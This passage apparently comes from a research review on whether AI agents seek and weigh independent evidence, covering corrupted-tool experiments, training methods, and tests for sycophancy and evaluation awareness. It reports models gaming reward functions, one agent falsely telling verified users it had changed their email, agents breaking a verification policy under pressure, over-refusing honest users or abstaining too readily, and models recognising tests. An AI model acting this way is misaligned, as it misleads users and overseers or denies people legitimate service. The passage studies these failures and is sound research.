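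The agents could make six calls for each paper, and the tool also offered a score meant to flag doubtful predictions. In 83% of cases the largest agent made one call and never looked at the score. Deferring to the network was still better than relying on its own judgement. Without the network, that agent was right on 16% to 42% of papers, depending on how similar they were to their neighbours in the citation graph, while the network was right on 30% to 71%. The prompt also told agents to consult tools before answering. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents skip an available check than that they were wrong to prefer the network.

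The trend may not extend to larger models. In Yang and colleagues' study, larger models generally adopted false content less often, though not with every tool. Among Kaynar and colleagues' agents, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed almost as many tasks correctly as DeepSeek-V4 but gave confident wrong answers more than three times as often.

Frontier models also struggle when they have already seen the contradictory evidence. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of them on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should complete and one in which it should stop or ask. In some pairs, the reason to stop was conflicting evidence, such as a file marked as the 2024 version when the official registry listed 2025. Agents handled both tasks correctly in only 28% of these pairs, the lowest score among eight categories, and the best model scored 40%. An agent that decided at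 random whether to act would score at most 25%.

In some of the tasks, a reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started, in the form of conflicting evidence, a failed tool or a newly discovered risk. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already read that reason in a tool's output. Giving an agent a second source is therefore not enough if the agent does not act when the sources disagree.

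### Checking corrupted detectors against raw traffic

Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, tested what an independent check adds when most of an agent's tools are wrong. The agents had to classify records of network traffic as normal or as one of five kinds of attack. They saw the verdicts of four automated detectors, each with a stated confidence, but not the traffic itself. Zhang made one, two or three of the detectors report the same wrong verdict, presenting an attack as normal traffic or normal traffic as an attack.

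The check goes back to the raw measurements of the traffic, which the corrupted detectors cannot alter. It compares each new record with known examples of every category and calculates a *trust score*:

trust score for a category = distance to the nearest example of any other category ÷ distance to the nearest example of this category.

Suppose a record lies 0.5 units from the nearest known example of a denial-of-service attack and 2 units from the nearest normal one, with all other categories further away. The attack category scores 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4, and the normal category scores 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25. A score above 1 supports a category, so the check supports the attack even if three detectors report normal traffic.

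Zhang's system uses the score as follows:

1. The four detectors vote with equal weight. The system ignores their stated confidence because a corrupted detector can state any confidence.
2. If at most one detector dissents and the check supports the winner, the system accepts that verdict.
3. Otherwise, either a fixed rule or a language model decides. The rule takes whichever of the two leading candidates has the higher trust score, provided the score is above 1, and abstains if neither qualifies. The language model reads the detectors' outputs and the scores.

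The table shows accuracy by the number of corrupted detectors, with abstentions counted as errors. The ranges cover two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and two patterns of corruption.

| Who decides | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no check | 97–100% | 50–88% | 16–42% | 0–13% |
| Detectors and check vote together | 100% | 100% | 86–87% | 53–54% |
| Fixed rule with the check | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80–83% |
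| Language model with the check | 100% | 100% | 89–92% | 84–88% |

Without the check, the models mostly counted detectors. When they accepted a false verdict, 95% of their explanations cited the number of detectors that agreed, which the corruption controlled. They also abstained too readily. Llama gave no verdict on 63% of 300 records where uncorrupted detectors disagreed, although a vote weighted by each detector's known reliability was at least 99% accurate.

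The fixed rule matched or beat the language model with up to two corrupted detectors because the trust score already pointed to the right answer and the rule only had to compare two numbers. The language model sometimes abstained or misread the score. In an earlier version of the system, the models accepted a corrupted verdict 307 times. The score favoured the true category every time, but 88% of the models' explanations cited the check as support for the wrong one. The language model had an advantage only with three corrupted detectors, where the rule often abstained because neither leading candidate had a score above 1, and only one of the four gains was statistically clear.

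These results show what an excellent check can do, but such checks may be rare. In this data, choosing the category of the nearest known example was right on every test record, so the detectors and the language model were unnecessary. The data comes from a 2017 laboratory network in which each kind of attack ran on a single day, and Zhang split it at random, so the test records closely resembled the known examples. The language models were also small, and larger ones might read the score more reliably.

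### When the check is wrong or the error has a motive

Zhang then made the check unreliable by mislabeling between 5% and 30% of the known examples. The check's own accuracy fell to between 90% and 59%. When at most one detector was corrupted, the system's accuracy also fell. A wrong trust score could overrule all four detectors even when they were right. Treating the check as a fifth vote worked much better in these cases, with accuracy of at least 98%.

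The result reversed when most detectors were corrupted. With three corrupted detectors and a noisy check, the system using a language model was right 52% to 81% of the time, compared with 7% to 27% for the vote. A designer therefore needs to estimate how often the check fails as well as how often the tools do. If a shop's courier often records the wrong parcel weight, a mismatch should count against a refund claim but not settle it.

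The check was also independent only of the detectors, because an attacker who changed the traffic itself would change the raw measurements that the check uses. Zhang did not test such an attack, and the corrupted detectors never adapted to the check.

The other experiments have a similar limit, because researchers' scripts introduced the errors. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audits an existing collection of scientific tools for faults, such as incomplete results that an agent could mistake for complete ones. Those faults are real, but nobody chose them to deceive the agent. A claimant with a motive, such as the journalist who forged board papers for the vending-machine agent Claudius, can pick a falsehood that is hard to check and keep pressing when the agent hesitates. But an agent may also be more suspicious of a stranger than of its own tools, so it could accept errors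 from faulty tools more or less often than lies from dishonest people.

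## Attempts to train agents to seek independent evidence

Warnings and labels did little to stop agents from repeating false results, so researchers have also tried training. Training could teach an agent to check claims, to do so through a channel that the claimant cannot influence, and to give the result due weight.

The shop's refund agent needs to make a check, use an independent channel, and weigh the result. If it asks the customer to forward the courier's report, it has made a check, but not through an independent channel. If it queries the courier directly and then ignores a parcel weight that is far too low for a mug, the query was wasted. The experiments below mostly trained agents to make checks or weigh results, and did much less to teach them which channels are independent.

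### Training on false search results

Yang and colleagues trained models to resist the altered search results they had used in their tests. They tried four standard methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains a model to imitate example runs. One version used 194 successful runs with correct search results. A "recovery" version added 64 runs in which a model had resisted a false result.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. In each of 327 pairs, the preferred answer resisted a false result and the other repeated it.
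- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)** is a form of reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Here, correct answers earned the reward, whether the search results were true or false.
- **On-policy distillation** lets a model write its own answers and moves its word choices towards those of a teacher model.

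For each of the first three methods, the table gives two changes in percentage points. The first is the change in how often false results were adopted, which should fall. The second is the change in accuracy when the search results were correct, which should not fall.

| Method | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −1.2 / −1.2 | +12.1 / −11.0 | −6.1 / −7.2 |
| SFT with recovery | −4.5 / −2.2 | +9.7 / −8.9 | +4.4 / −3.6 |
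| DPO | −4.7 / −1.7 | −1.4 / −0.7 | −1.1 / −0.2 |
| GRPO | −2.5 / −0.7 | +2.4 / +0.2 | +0.8 / 0.0 |

Only DPO reduced adoption in all three models, and in its best result Qwen3-30B still repeated 78.4% of the false answers it received. GRPO raised adoption in two of the three models, but none of its changes was statistically significant. Plain SFT on Gemma produced the largest reduction in adoption, but an even larger loss of accuracy.

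Distillation did worst. Yang and colleagues tried it on a smaller model, Gemma-4-12B, with three shares of false results in the training data. Accuracy with correct results fell from 93.1% to 58.6–73.0%, and adoption rose from 79.1% to 80.6–82.2%.

These experiments trained models to weigh evidence but not to look for it, because each DPO and GRPO example started after the search had returned its results. In a quarter of GRPO's false examples, four of the five search results still gave the correct answer, so the model could compare them. In the rest, the model had little except its own memory to check the results against. If that memory lacks the answer, all the model's attempts are likely to fail, and equal scores within a group give GRPO no training signal.

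The training sets also had only a few hundred examples each. More data might help, and so might a second source that the model could learn to consult.

### Rewarding searches that find the right evidence

Reinforcement learning has worked better where agents could search for evidence and the evidence was true. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained two models with about 3 billion parameters each to check factual claims. The model can search a collection of texts up to three times. It then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient, and lists the evidence it relied on. The reward is

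reward = label score × validity weight + evidence overlap + format score.

A correct label scores 2 and a correctly formatted run scores 1. Evidence overlap is the number of items in both the model's list and the reference list, divided by the number in either. The validity weight is 1 if the model cited all the reference evidence, 0.5 if it cited more than half, and 0 otherwise. A lucky guess without evidence therefore earns nothing for its label, unless the evidence for the claim really is insufficient, in which case the weight is always 1.

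He et al. measured how often both the label and the evidence were right. For Qwen2.5-3B, this share rose on all five test sets. The largest gain was from 19.0% to 49.1% on FEVER, a set of short claims, and the smallest was from 46.3% to 53.7%. Imitating runs by the larger model GPT-4o had almost no effect on the FEVER score (19.9%).

Another version trained with the same reward but received the evidence in its prompt instead of searching for it. It reached only 30.1% on FEVER, which suggests that much of the gain came from practice in searching, not just in weighing evidence.

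On some test sets, the model improved mainly at recognising insufficient evidence. On scientific claims, the share it got right rose from 64% to 90% where the evidence was insufficient, but only from 2% to 11% where the evidence supported the claim. He and colleagues also assumed that the collection was trustworthy, so the model did not have to judge whether its source was reliable.

Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MM-VeriAgent*, gave an agent a choice of nine tools for checking posts that combine an image with text. The agent can make up to three calls. It then classifies the post as genuine, false in its text, false in its image, or a mismatch between the two. The reward is

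reward = 0.3 × veracity + 2 × source + 2 × source × evidence overlap + 0.3 × format.

"Veracity" is 1 if the agent correctly judges whether the post is real or fake. "Source" is 1 if the agent picks the right category out of four, so it rewards identifying the kind of falsehood and doesn't depend on where the evidence came from. The evidence counts only if the category is right.

| Version of the agent (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | Accuracy on the four categories |
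|---|---|
| Untrained, no tools | 34.3% |
| Untrained, with tools | 26.0% |
| SFT on 8,000 examples | 59.6% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 59.8% |
| SFT on 8,000, then GRPO on 2,000 | 70.4% |
| The same, without the evidence reward | 66.1% |

The most useful comparison is between the two versions that used 10,000 examples, because it shows that the gain from reinforcement learning did not come from extra data.

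The agent learned which tools suit which posts, but several of the tools only examine the image for forensic artifacts. The most valuable single tool generates a description of the image, which the agent can compare with the text. Accuracy fell to 58.3% without it, compared with 63.1% without the four text tools, which include two kinds of web search. The agent also couldn't ask its own questions, because each call specified only the name of a tool. During training, the system replayed tool outputs recorded in advance.

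*ToE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to training a system to choose where it looks for evidence. Its fact-checking system includes a small network that selects the next step. It can search the general web, Wikipedia, academic papers, fact-checking sites, social media or Reddit, look specifically for counter-evidence, or stop. Each search is rewarded for making the verdict more reliable, as estimated by another network, with smaller bonuses for changing the verdict and finding new evidence. An authoritative source adds 0.1 to the reward, and every search subtracts 0.01.

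The network learned to match sources to topics. In a test on 30 claims, it used academic papers most for scientific claims and fact-checking sites most for political ones. Wang and colleagues also tested the whole system on false claims that had been made more persuasive or backed by planted passages. The system was right 64% of the time when it ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 40% for the best rival. On a smaller model, it led by only 54% to 52%.

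Every claim in that test was false, so the scores don't measure sensitivity. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the trained network from that of the rest of the system, which breaks claims into parts and combines the verdicts.

### Learning to request tests and inspect objects

Doctors often have to decide which test to order before they can make a diagnosis. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 959 pathology cases. Given a patient's history and the findings under a microscope, it lists possible diseases and requests further examinations. If its answer has the right format, the reward is

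reward = diagnosis score + examination bonus − penalty for exploiting the scoring.

The diagnosis score depends on the position *i* of the correct disease in a list of *n* candidates:

diagnosis score = e^(−i/τ) ÷ (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ)).

The score is zero if the correct disease is missing from the list. For initial diagnoses, τ is 0.8, so with three candidates the score is 0.73 if the correct disease is ranked first, 0.21 if it is second and 0.06 if it is third. The examination bonus is only 0.1, and the model receives it if a larger language model judges that the requested tests could distinguish between the listed diseases.

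The trained model listed the correct disease in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.3% for an untrained model more than four times its size. After seeing test results, it ranked the correct disease first in 38.2% of cases, compared with 31.4% for the larger model. The main comparison omits the 7-billion-parameter model as it was before training, so it doesn't show how much the training added.

The training also involved less evidence-seeking than the paper's title suggests. Hua and colleagues built a simulator that returns examination results but did not connect it to the training loop. The model earned a bonus for a sensible request but never saw the result. It learned to use test results from cases that already contained them.

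By contrast, *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that see the result of each action before choosing the next. In one task, an object is under one of four cups, and the agent has already lifted two without finding it. If it guesses now, it will be right half the time, and a reward for correct answers is the same for a lucky guess as for a careful search.

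The method uses the simulator's rules to calculate which answers are still possible given what the agent has seen. It then scores each action by how likely a near-ideal decision-maker would be to take it with the same evidence. Lifting another cup scores about 0, while naming either of the remaining cups scores about −7.4, even if the guess is right.

Across three models and three sets of tasks, this training raised accuracy by an average of 17.1 percentage points. Rewarding only the final answer lowered accuracy by 1.0 point with GRPO and 5.1 points with PPO, another reinforcement learning method.

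One set of tasks, RoboQuest, takes place in simulated kitchens that the agents had not seen in training. They have to search, inspect objects and test them, for instance by weighing parcels to find the odd one out.

| Model | Correct | Answered too early | Evidence-gathering actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 28% → 61% | 72% → 22% | 3.1 → 10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36% → 63% | 63% → 20% | 4.7 → 10.1 |
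| Qwen3.5-4B | 40% → 54% | 53% → 29% | 5.5 → 8.0 |

This is good evidence that training can make an agent keep checking until it has enough evidence, and that the habit can carry over to new tasks. But the agents did not learn to choose better checks. Each of their actions gave them about as much information as an untrained model's, and with the same amount of evidence they answered no more accurately than the untrained model.

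The method also needs a simulator that can list every possible answer and rule some out after each observation, which nobody can build for a refund claim. The observations in the training tasks were always true, so the agents could not learn to consider whether somebody had arranged what they saw.

### Training an agent to collect its own proof

In *SmartSnap*, Cai, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained agents to operate an Android phone and then prove that they had completed the task. As proof, the agent selects a few of its actions, each paired with the phone's response. It can also take extra actions to produce better proof. After recording an expense, for example, it might open the list of transactions to show the new entry.

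A language model then judges the task from this selection. The agent receives a reward of 0.2 for relevant evidence, even if it shows that the agent failed, and another 0.8 for proof that the task is complete. The penalty for a badly formatted submission is 1.0. A further penalty discourages long submissions, and the agents ended up submitting about 1.5 pieces of evidence on average.

Qwen3-8B's success rate on 138 tasks rose from 10.1% to 26.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 36.2% after reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved as much, but Qwen2.5-7B gained almost nothing from reinforcement learning. A different language model judged success from the full record of each run. The study did not test reinforcement learning with a training judge that saw the full record, so the effect of collecting proof is unclear.

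This evidence is better than a written report because the agent cannot rewrite the phone's responses. But the agent still chooses what the judge sees. Cai and colleagues tell the judge to assume that anything missing from the evidence did not happen. This stops an agent from getting credit for steps it cannot prove, but it also makes the judge assume that omitted mistakes never happened. If the agent records an expense twice and submits only the screen showing the first entry being saved, the judge will see a correct result.

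The design suggests a risk that agents could learn to hide mistakes in this way, but Cai and colleagues do not report that any did. The risk would be smaller if the reward came from a verifier like VAGEN, which can query the phone itself.

### When a reward for correct answers makes checking pay

An agent may learn not to check even if its reward depends entirely on being right. Suppose the refund agent earns 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, and a share *p* of the claims in training are false. An agent that approves every claim earns 1 − *p* on average.

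Now suppose that each check costs 0.02 of reward, corrects the decision on 90% of false claims and never spoils a decision on a true one. An agent that always checks is wrong on the other 10% of false claims, so it earns 1 − 0.1*p* − 0.02. Checking pays if

1 − 0.1*p* − 0.02 > 1 − *p*,

which simplifies to 0.9*p* > 0.02, or *p* > 2.2%. If only 1% of the training claims are false, the agent earns 0.990 by never checking and 0.979 by always checking, so training would favour the careless policy.

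Less generous assumptions raise the threshold. If checking also makes the agent refuse 5% of honest customers, it is worthwhile only when more than 7.4% of claims are false. If the agent can already catch 60% of the fakes by looking at the photo, a check can help only with the remaining 40%, and the original threshold rises from 2.2% to 5.6%. An agent trained on clumsy fakes could therefore learn that checking isn't worthwhile, and then face much better fakes once deployed.

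GRPO can magnify the effect of a small penalty for checking. In its usual form, it divides the difference between an attempt's score and the group's average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose half the attempts in each group make the check. On a true claim, all attempts reach the right decision, scoring 0.98 with a check and 1 without. Because the standard deviation is so small, these scores become advantages of −1 and +1. On a false claim, the attempts with a check score 0.88 more on average, but after the division their average advantage is only about +0.9.

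Training on a true claim therefore discourages checking slightly more than training on a false claim encourages it, so training favours checks only if more than about 53% of the claims are false. This calculation assumes the attempts differ only in whether they check. Other differences between the scores would weaken the effect. A developer could avoid the problem by leaving out the division.

### Checking by ritual and trusting a name

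Developers could respond by rewarding the check itself, but agents can learn to satisfy a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. Researchers have observed this in related training. Hua and colleagues found that models added rare diseases to every list or gave diagnoses vague enough to match many diseases, so they added the penalty for exploiting the scoring. When He and colleagues removed the validity weight, their Qwen model began to cite complete evidence much less often after about 60 training steps, which suggests it had found a shortcut to the right label.

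Sin and colleagues observed a similar gap between words and actions. They rewarded one model only for correctly stating which answers were still possible, not for what it did next. Its accuracy in the kitchens was 19.7%, compared with 34.0% for an untrained model that also stated its beliefs. An agent may therefore learn to describe its uncertainty without learning to act on it.

Agents trained with these methods may also learn to run checks and ignore the results, although this risk is an inference. If every query to the courier earned a bonus, the refund agent could query the courier about every mug and then approve the refund whatever the answer. Yang and colleagues observed something similar in agents without special training. Nearly all of them ran more code when the code executor returned false numbers, but many still reported a false number. It is therefore a poor idea to reward agents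 for the number of checks they run. Rewarding correct decisions gives an agent a reason to use the results, but only if some results in training should change its decision.

An agent could also learn to trust a channel because of its label rather than because of what makes it reliable. Suppose that in training the courier's records are always accurate and the customer's photos are often fake. The agent could do well by trusting anything labelled "courier", but it would then trust a courier field that a chatbot had filled in from the customer's complaint. This risk is also inferred, since none of these studies tested for it.

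In Wang and colleagues' system, a language model decides whether a document comes from an authoritative source, using the document's text and details such as its web address and author. If an official site copied a false claim from the claimant, the claim could earn the reward's bonus for authoritative sources. None of the reward formulas in these studies depends on who could have altered a source or where its information came from.

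A developer could make a channel's name less useful by changing which channel is unreliable from one training case to the next. In some cases, the courier's entry would come from a scanner at the depot, and in others from a form the customer filled in. The agent would need some way to find out which, such as a log of who wrote each entry. It could then earn the reward consistently only by checking the source.

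## How to test whether an agent prefers independent evidence

A developer needs to test whether training has taught an agent to consider where its evidence comes from. Two obvious measures are misleading. Counting checks favours an agent that routinely queries the courier but ignores the answer. Counting how often false claims fool the agent favours one that refuses everyone. The adoption rate has the same weakness, because an agent can bring it to zero by ignoring its tools.

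### Separating good judgement from strictness

Signal detection theory deals with this by using two measures. The first is sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H and F are again the shares of true and false claims that an agent accepts. The second is *bias*, which measures how strict the agent is:

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

Bias is zero if the agent rejects true claims as often as it accepts false ones, negative if it accepts claims too readily, and positive if it is too reluctant to accept them. Here are two invented agents.

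| Agent | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| B | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |

Agent B accepts a quarter as many false claims as agent A only because it is stricter. If A were strict enough to accept only 5% of false claims, it would still accept about 68% of true ones, compared with B's 60%. B's strictness is also expensive. If 5% of claims for a $15 mug are false and refusing an honest customer costs $5, A's mistakes cost the shop about 63 cents per claim and B's cost $1.94, while paying everyone would cost 75 cents.

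An agent that refuses everything has H and F of zero, for which z is undefined. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count of acceptances and 1 to each total number of claims. With 100 true and 100 false claims, both rates become about 0.5%, so d′ is 0 and c is 2.6, which means the agent does not distinguish true claims from false ones and is extremely strict.

### Agents under pressure from right and wrong users

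*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, October 2026) applied these measures to seven models from four companies to test their *epistemic vigilance*, the ability to judge both the source of a message and its content. A vigilant agent gives in to a user who is right and resists one who is wrong.

Each model first answered questions in subjects such as law, health, science and mathematics. The researchers kept only questions that it answered the same way four times, up to 150 that it always got right and up to 150 that it always got wrong. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer to the first group and the correct answer to the second. The user applied the same pressure in both groups, by simply disagreeing, claiming expertise, repeating the answer, or naming a textbook that the model could not open. H is now the share of conversations in which the model gave in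 to a user who was right, and F is the share in which it gave in to a user who was wrong.

| Model | Plain disagreement: gave in to wrong / right user | d′ | Cited textbook: gave in to wrong / right user | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3% / 40% | 1.6 | 14% / 70% | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% / 46% | 1.6 | 14% / 67% | 1.5 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% / 83% | 0.9 | 78% / 86% | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56% / 84% | 0.9 | 81% / 91% | 0.4 |
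| Ministral 3 3B | 74% / 90% | 0.6 | 74% / 86% | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% / 79% | 0.7 | 97% / 93% | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% / 99% | – | 96% / 98% | – |

Only the two GPT-6 models discriminated well. Llama gave in so often that its d′ cannot be estimated reliably, although it changed only 4% of its correct answers when the user just asked it to double-check.

Citations made five of the seven models (all except Llama and the smallest Ministral) more likely to give in. They also made DeepSeek and the three Ministral models worse at telling right users from wrong ones. This is surprising because the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that knew the real titles could have used them as evidence. This difference also makes the GPT-6 results harder to interpret, since those models may have recognised some of the books. More forceful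 wording added little, and the GPT-6 models gave in less often to stronger statements.

Basta and colleagues also told three of the models to change an answer only if an argument or fact survived re-examination. With this instruction, Llama gave in to wrong users who claimed expertise in 11% of cases instead of 97%. But it also accepted correct challenges of the same kind in only 38% of cases instead of 99%, so a test that counted only how often users fooled the model would overstate the improvement. GPT-6 Luna likewise became stricter without getting better at telling correct challenges from wrong ones.

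One limitation is that each d′ compares different questions. The questions a model consistently gets wrong may be harder, which could make the model less able to recognise a valid correction.

### When the agent has to act

A second experiment tested actions instead of answers. A customer-support agent was allowed to change the email address on an account only if a system note reported that the user had passed verification. The simulated user asked for the change and then applied pressure, for instance by claiming authority or insisting. Each model went through 960 conversations without valid verification and 480 with it.

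Five models never made the change without valid verification and carried out at least 98% of verified requests. One was Llama, which had given up nearly all its correct answers in the first experiment. A model's tendency to give in on answers therefore did not predict whether it would break the policy.

The other two models resemble agents A and B. Ministral 3B broke the policy in 8% of the conversations without valid verification, mostly after a claim of authority, but refused only 3% of verified users. Ministral 8B broke it in 1.3%, but refused half of the verified users. From these counts, d′ is about 3.3 for the 3B model and at most 2.2 for the 8B model, so the 3B model was better at telling verified users from unverified ones, even though it broke the policy more often. The 8B model also falsely told 20% of verified users that it had changed the address.

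However, the system note in the user's first message gave the verification result, and the agent was instructed to trust it. The experiment shows that several models give proper weight to a reliable result they are given, but it does not test whether they would look for that result themselves. In the first experiment, the models had no outside source to consult. Basta and colleagues suggest studying verification tools next.

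### Crossing the photo with the courier's record

The following test of the preference itself is a proposal that combines existing methods, and its results are invented. It varies the quality of the artifact and the content of an independent channel separately, so a tester can see which one changes the agent's decision.

1. For each refund claim, the tester prepares two photos of the cracked mug. One is polished, and the other is crude, with bad lighting and clumsy edges.
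2. The tester also prepares two courier records. One confirms the claim with a driver's note about a crushed box, and the other refutes it by showing that the parcel is still at the depot.
3. The agent sees all four combinations in separate sessions and decides each time whether to pay.

Crossing factors in this way is a standard method. In a study of AI judges, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) ran all 16 combinations of four factors on the same 166 answers to measure how much each factor contributed. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) used a related design that changed only a claim's verification status, and found that greater caution also reduced approval of safe requests.

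Suppose the agent accepts these shares of the claims.

| | Courier confirms | Courier refutes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished photo | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
| Crude photo | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Average | 87.5% | 25% | |

The *channel effect* is the difference between the column averages, 87.5 − 25 = 62.5 percentage points. The *artifact effect* is the difference between the row averages, 67.5 − 45 = 22.5 points. The agent gives the courier's record far more weight than the look of the photo, but when the photo is polished, the agent still pays 40% of the claims that the courier refutes. If the record is always right, an ideal agent would have a channel effect of 100 points and an artifact effect of zero.

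The signal detection measures d′ and c help explain the 40%. In this version of the test, a claim is true exactly when the courier confirms it, so each row has its own d′ and c. Replacing a crude photo with a polished one lowers d′ only from 2.12 to 1.90, but moves c from 0.22 to −0.70. The polished photo therefore mainly makes the agent more willing to pay, and has less effect on its ability to tell the two kinds of record apart. If a developer responded by making the agent stricter, it would also turn away more honest customers who take bad photos.

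If each of the four cells has 100 claims and the decisions are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the artifact effect would run from about 15 to 30 points. That is precise enough to show that the photo matters, but not to compare two similar agents.

### Whether the agent asks for the record

The table measures how the agent weighs a record it has already seen. To find out whether the agent would look for one, the tester runs the same claims again but makes the record available only through a courier lookup tool. The instructions list this tool among the agent's other tools and don't suggest using it. The tester then counts how often the agent looks up the record before deciding.

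Both measurements are necessary because an agent can do well on one and badly on the other. If the agent looks up the record in only 30% of cases, regardless of the claim, the record changes its overall acceptance rate by only about 19 points (0.30 × 62.5). An agent can also run a check and then ignore the result. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) measured in separate trials whether models could judge a proposed answer and whether they would adopt it. On one set of logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected when asked to judge them.

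It also matters which claims the agent looks up. Suppose it looks up 60% of the claims with crude photos but only 10% of those with polished ones. Its average of 35% looks moderate, but it rarely checks the fakes that are hardest to recognise by eye.

An agent may be willing to check a claim without preferring independent evidence. To measure the preference, the tester can let the agent make only one check, either analysing the photo's pixels or looking up the courier's record. The two checks should require equal resources, and the tester should shuffle their order and change their names. Otherwise the agent might simply be choosing the first tool on the list.

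### Decoy channels

A decoy channel can expose an agent that trusts anything called "courier". The decoy has the same kind of name and format as a genuine channel, but the claimant secretly runs it. For example, the customer could supply a link to a fake courier tracking page that they built.

The decoy should confirm every claim, true or false, so its answer contains no information. An agent that understands this will accept about as many claims with the decoy as with no channel. Suppose an agent accepts 60% of claims without a channel and 90% when the genuine courier confirms them. If it accepts 62% when the decoy confirms them, it has mostly ignored the decoy. If it accepts 88%, it is responding to the decoy's name or format.

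The test is fair only if the agent can discover who controls the channel, for example from the web address's registration or a log of who wrote each entry. Testers can score how well the agent traces information to its origin. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs an AI judge to find each source's "evidence root", the act of reporting or measurement that its support ultimately comes from. Two articles based on the same press release have the same root, so they count as one source.

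Existing results suggest that decoys would fool many models. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave AI judges false claims about invented people. One judge, phi4, called 33% of them true after reading one report and 96% after reading three copies of it. Two of the judges, including phi4, ignored a note saying that all the copies came from a single source. Gemini 2.5 Pro took such notes into account, but without one it accepted every false claim supported by three differently worded reports. A tester should therefore word the decoy's answer differently from the customer's message.

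Partial dependence is harder to test than outright copying. If *m* reports all have the same correlation ρ with one another, *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) gives the number of independent reports that they are worth in a simple statistical model:

effective number = m ÷ [1 + ρ(m − 1)].

Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 provide only about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, so a thorough test would include channels that share some of the claimant's information as well as channels that the claimant fully controls.

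The tester should also check whether the agent acts on what it notices. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tests separately whether AI verifiers recognise that two medical reports describe the same trial, and whether they avoid counting that trial twice. For the shop, the tester could ask the agent in a separate session who controls the tracking page, and compare its answer with its decisions.

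### New channels, costs and errors

An agent trained on couriers and banks may have learned only that those two channels are reliable. The tester should keep some kinds of channel out of training, such as a building's entry log or a warehouse scale, and compare the channel effect for these with the effect for familiar ones. Some of the decoys should also be new.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) derives a rule for an agent that can act, hand the decision over, or first pay for an imperfect check. Suppose 5% of claims are false, the courier's record is right 90% of the time for true and false claims alike, and passing a claim to a member of staff costs $5. For claims below about $16, the agent should approve the claim whatever the record shows, so a check is useless. For claims above about $860, even a confirming record leaves too much risk, so the agent should go straight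 to staff. Between those amounts a check can be worthwhile, and for a $100 claim it is worth up to $3.80. A test with claims of several sizes and checks at several prices can show whether the agent follows this pattern or checks everything by habit.

**The channel may sometimes be wrong.** If the record is right only 80% of the time and 5% of claims are false, a record that contradicts a claim raises the chance that the claim is false to only 17%. If refusing an honest customer costs $5, paying for a $15 mug would still be cheaper on average than refusing. The tester therefore has to tell the agent how reliable the channel is and how common false claims are, or give it enough past cases to work this out.

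Kawada and Kellis found that errors models were already inclined to make hurt their performance more than random errors at the same rate. In their example, a calculator returns 137 instead of 127 for 4 × 28 + 15. The last digit is right, so 137 passes a quick check that 138 would fail. A test that uses only absurd errors would make an agent look more careful than it is.

Sometimes no independent check is available, because the courier has no record and the customer has thrown the mug away. If the stakes are high enough, the agent should say that it can't decide and pass the claim on. To stop an agent from scoring well by always doing this, the tester can use paired tasks like those of Liu and colleagues, where the agent should complete one task and stop on the other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of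 their 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly.

The tester should check the log of actions as well as the agent's final message, because a written refusal is of little use if the agent has already paid. Some agents in that study cancelled a flight, discovered they could not rebook it, and only then reported a problem.

Judges can also abstain too rarely or too often. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that AI judges often chose one side when the evidence was mixed, even after listing evidence for both. By contrast, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) gave ten judges identical evidence, and all of them abstained on some claims that the reference answers marked as supported or refuted. Some of that evidence may have been incomplete, so some of the abstentions may have been correct. A tester can avoid this uncertainty by deciding in advance which cases the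 available evidence can settle.

### Agents that recognise the test

All these measurements assume that the agent would behave the same way in real use, but it might not if it can tell it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to decide whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5, and the newest model from each of three major companies did better than its predecessors. These scores measure whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or change their behaviour.

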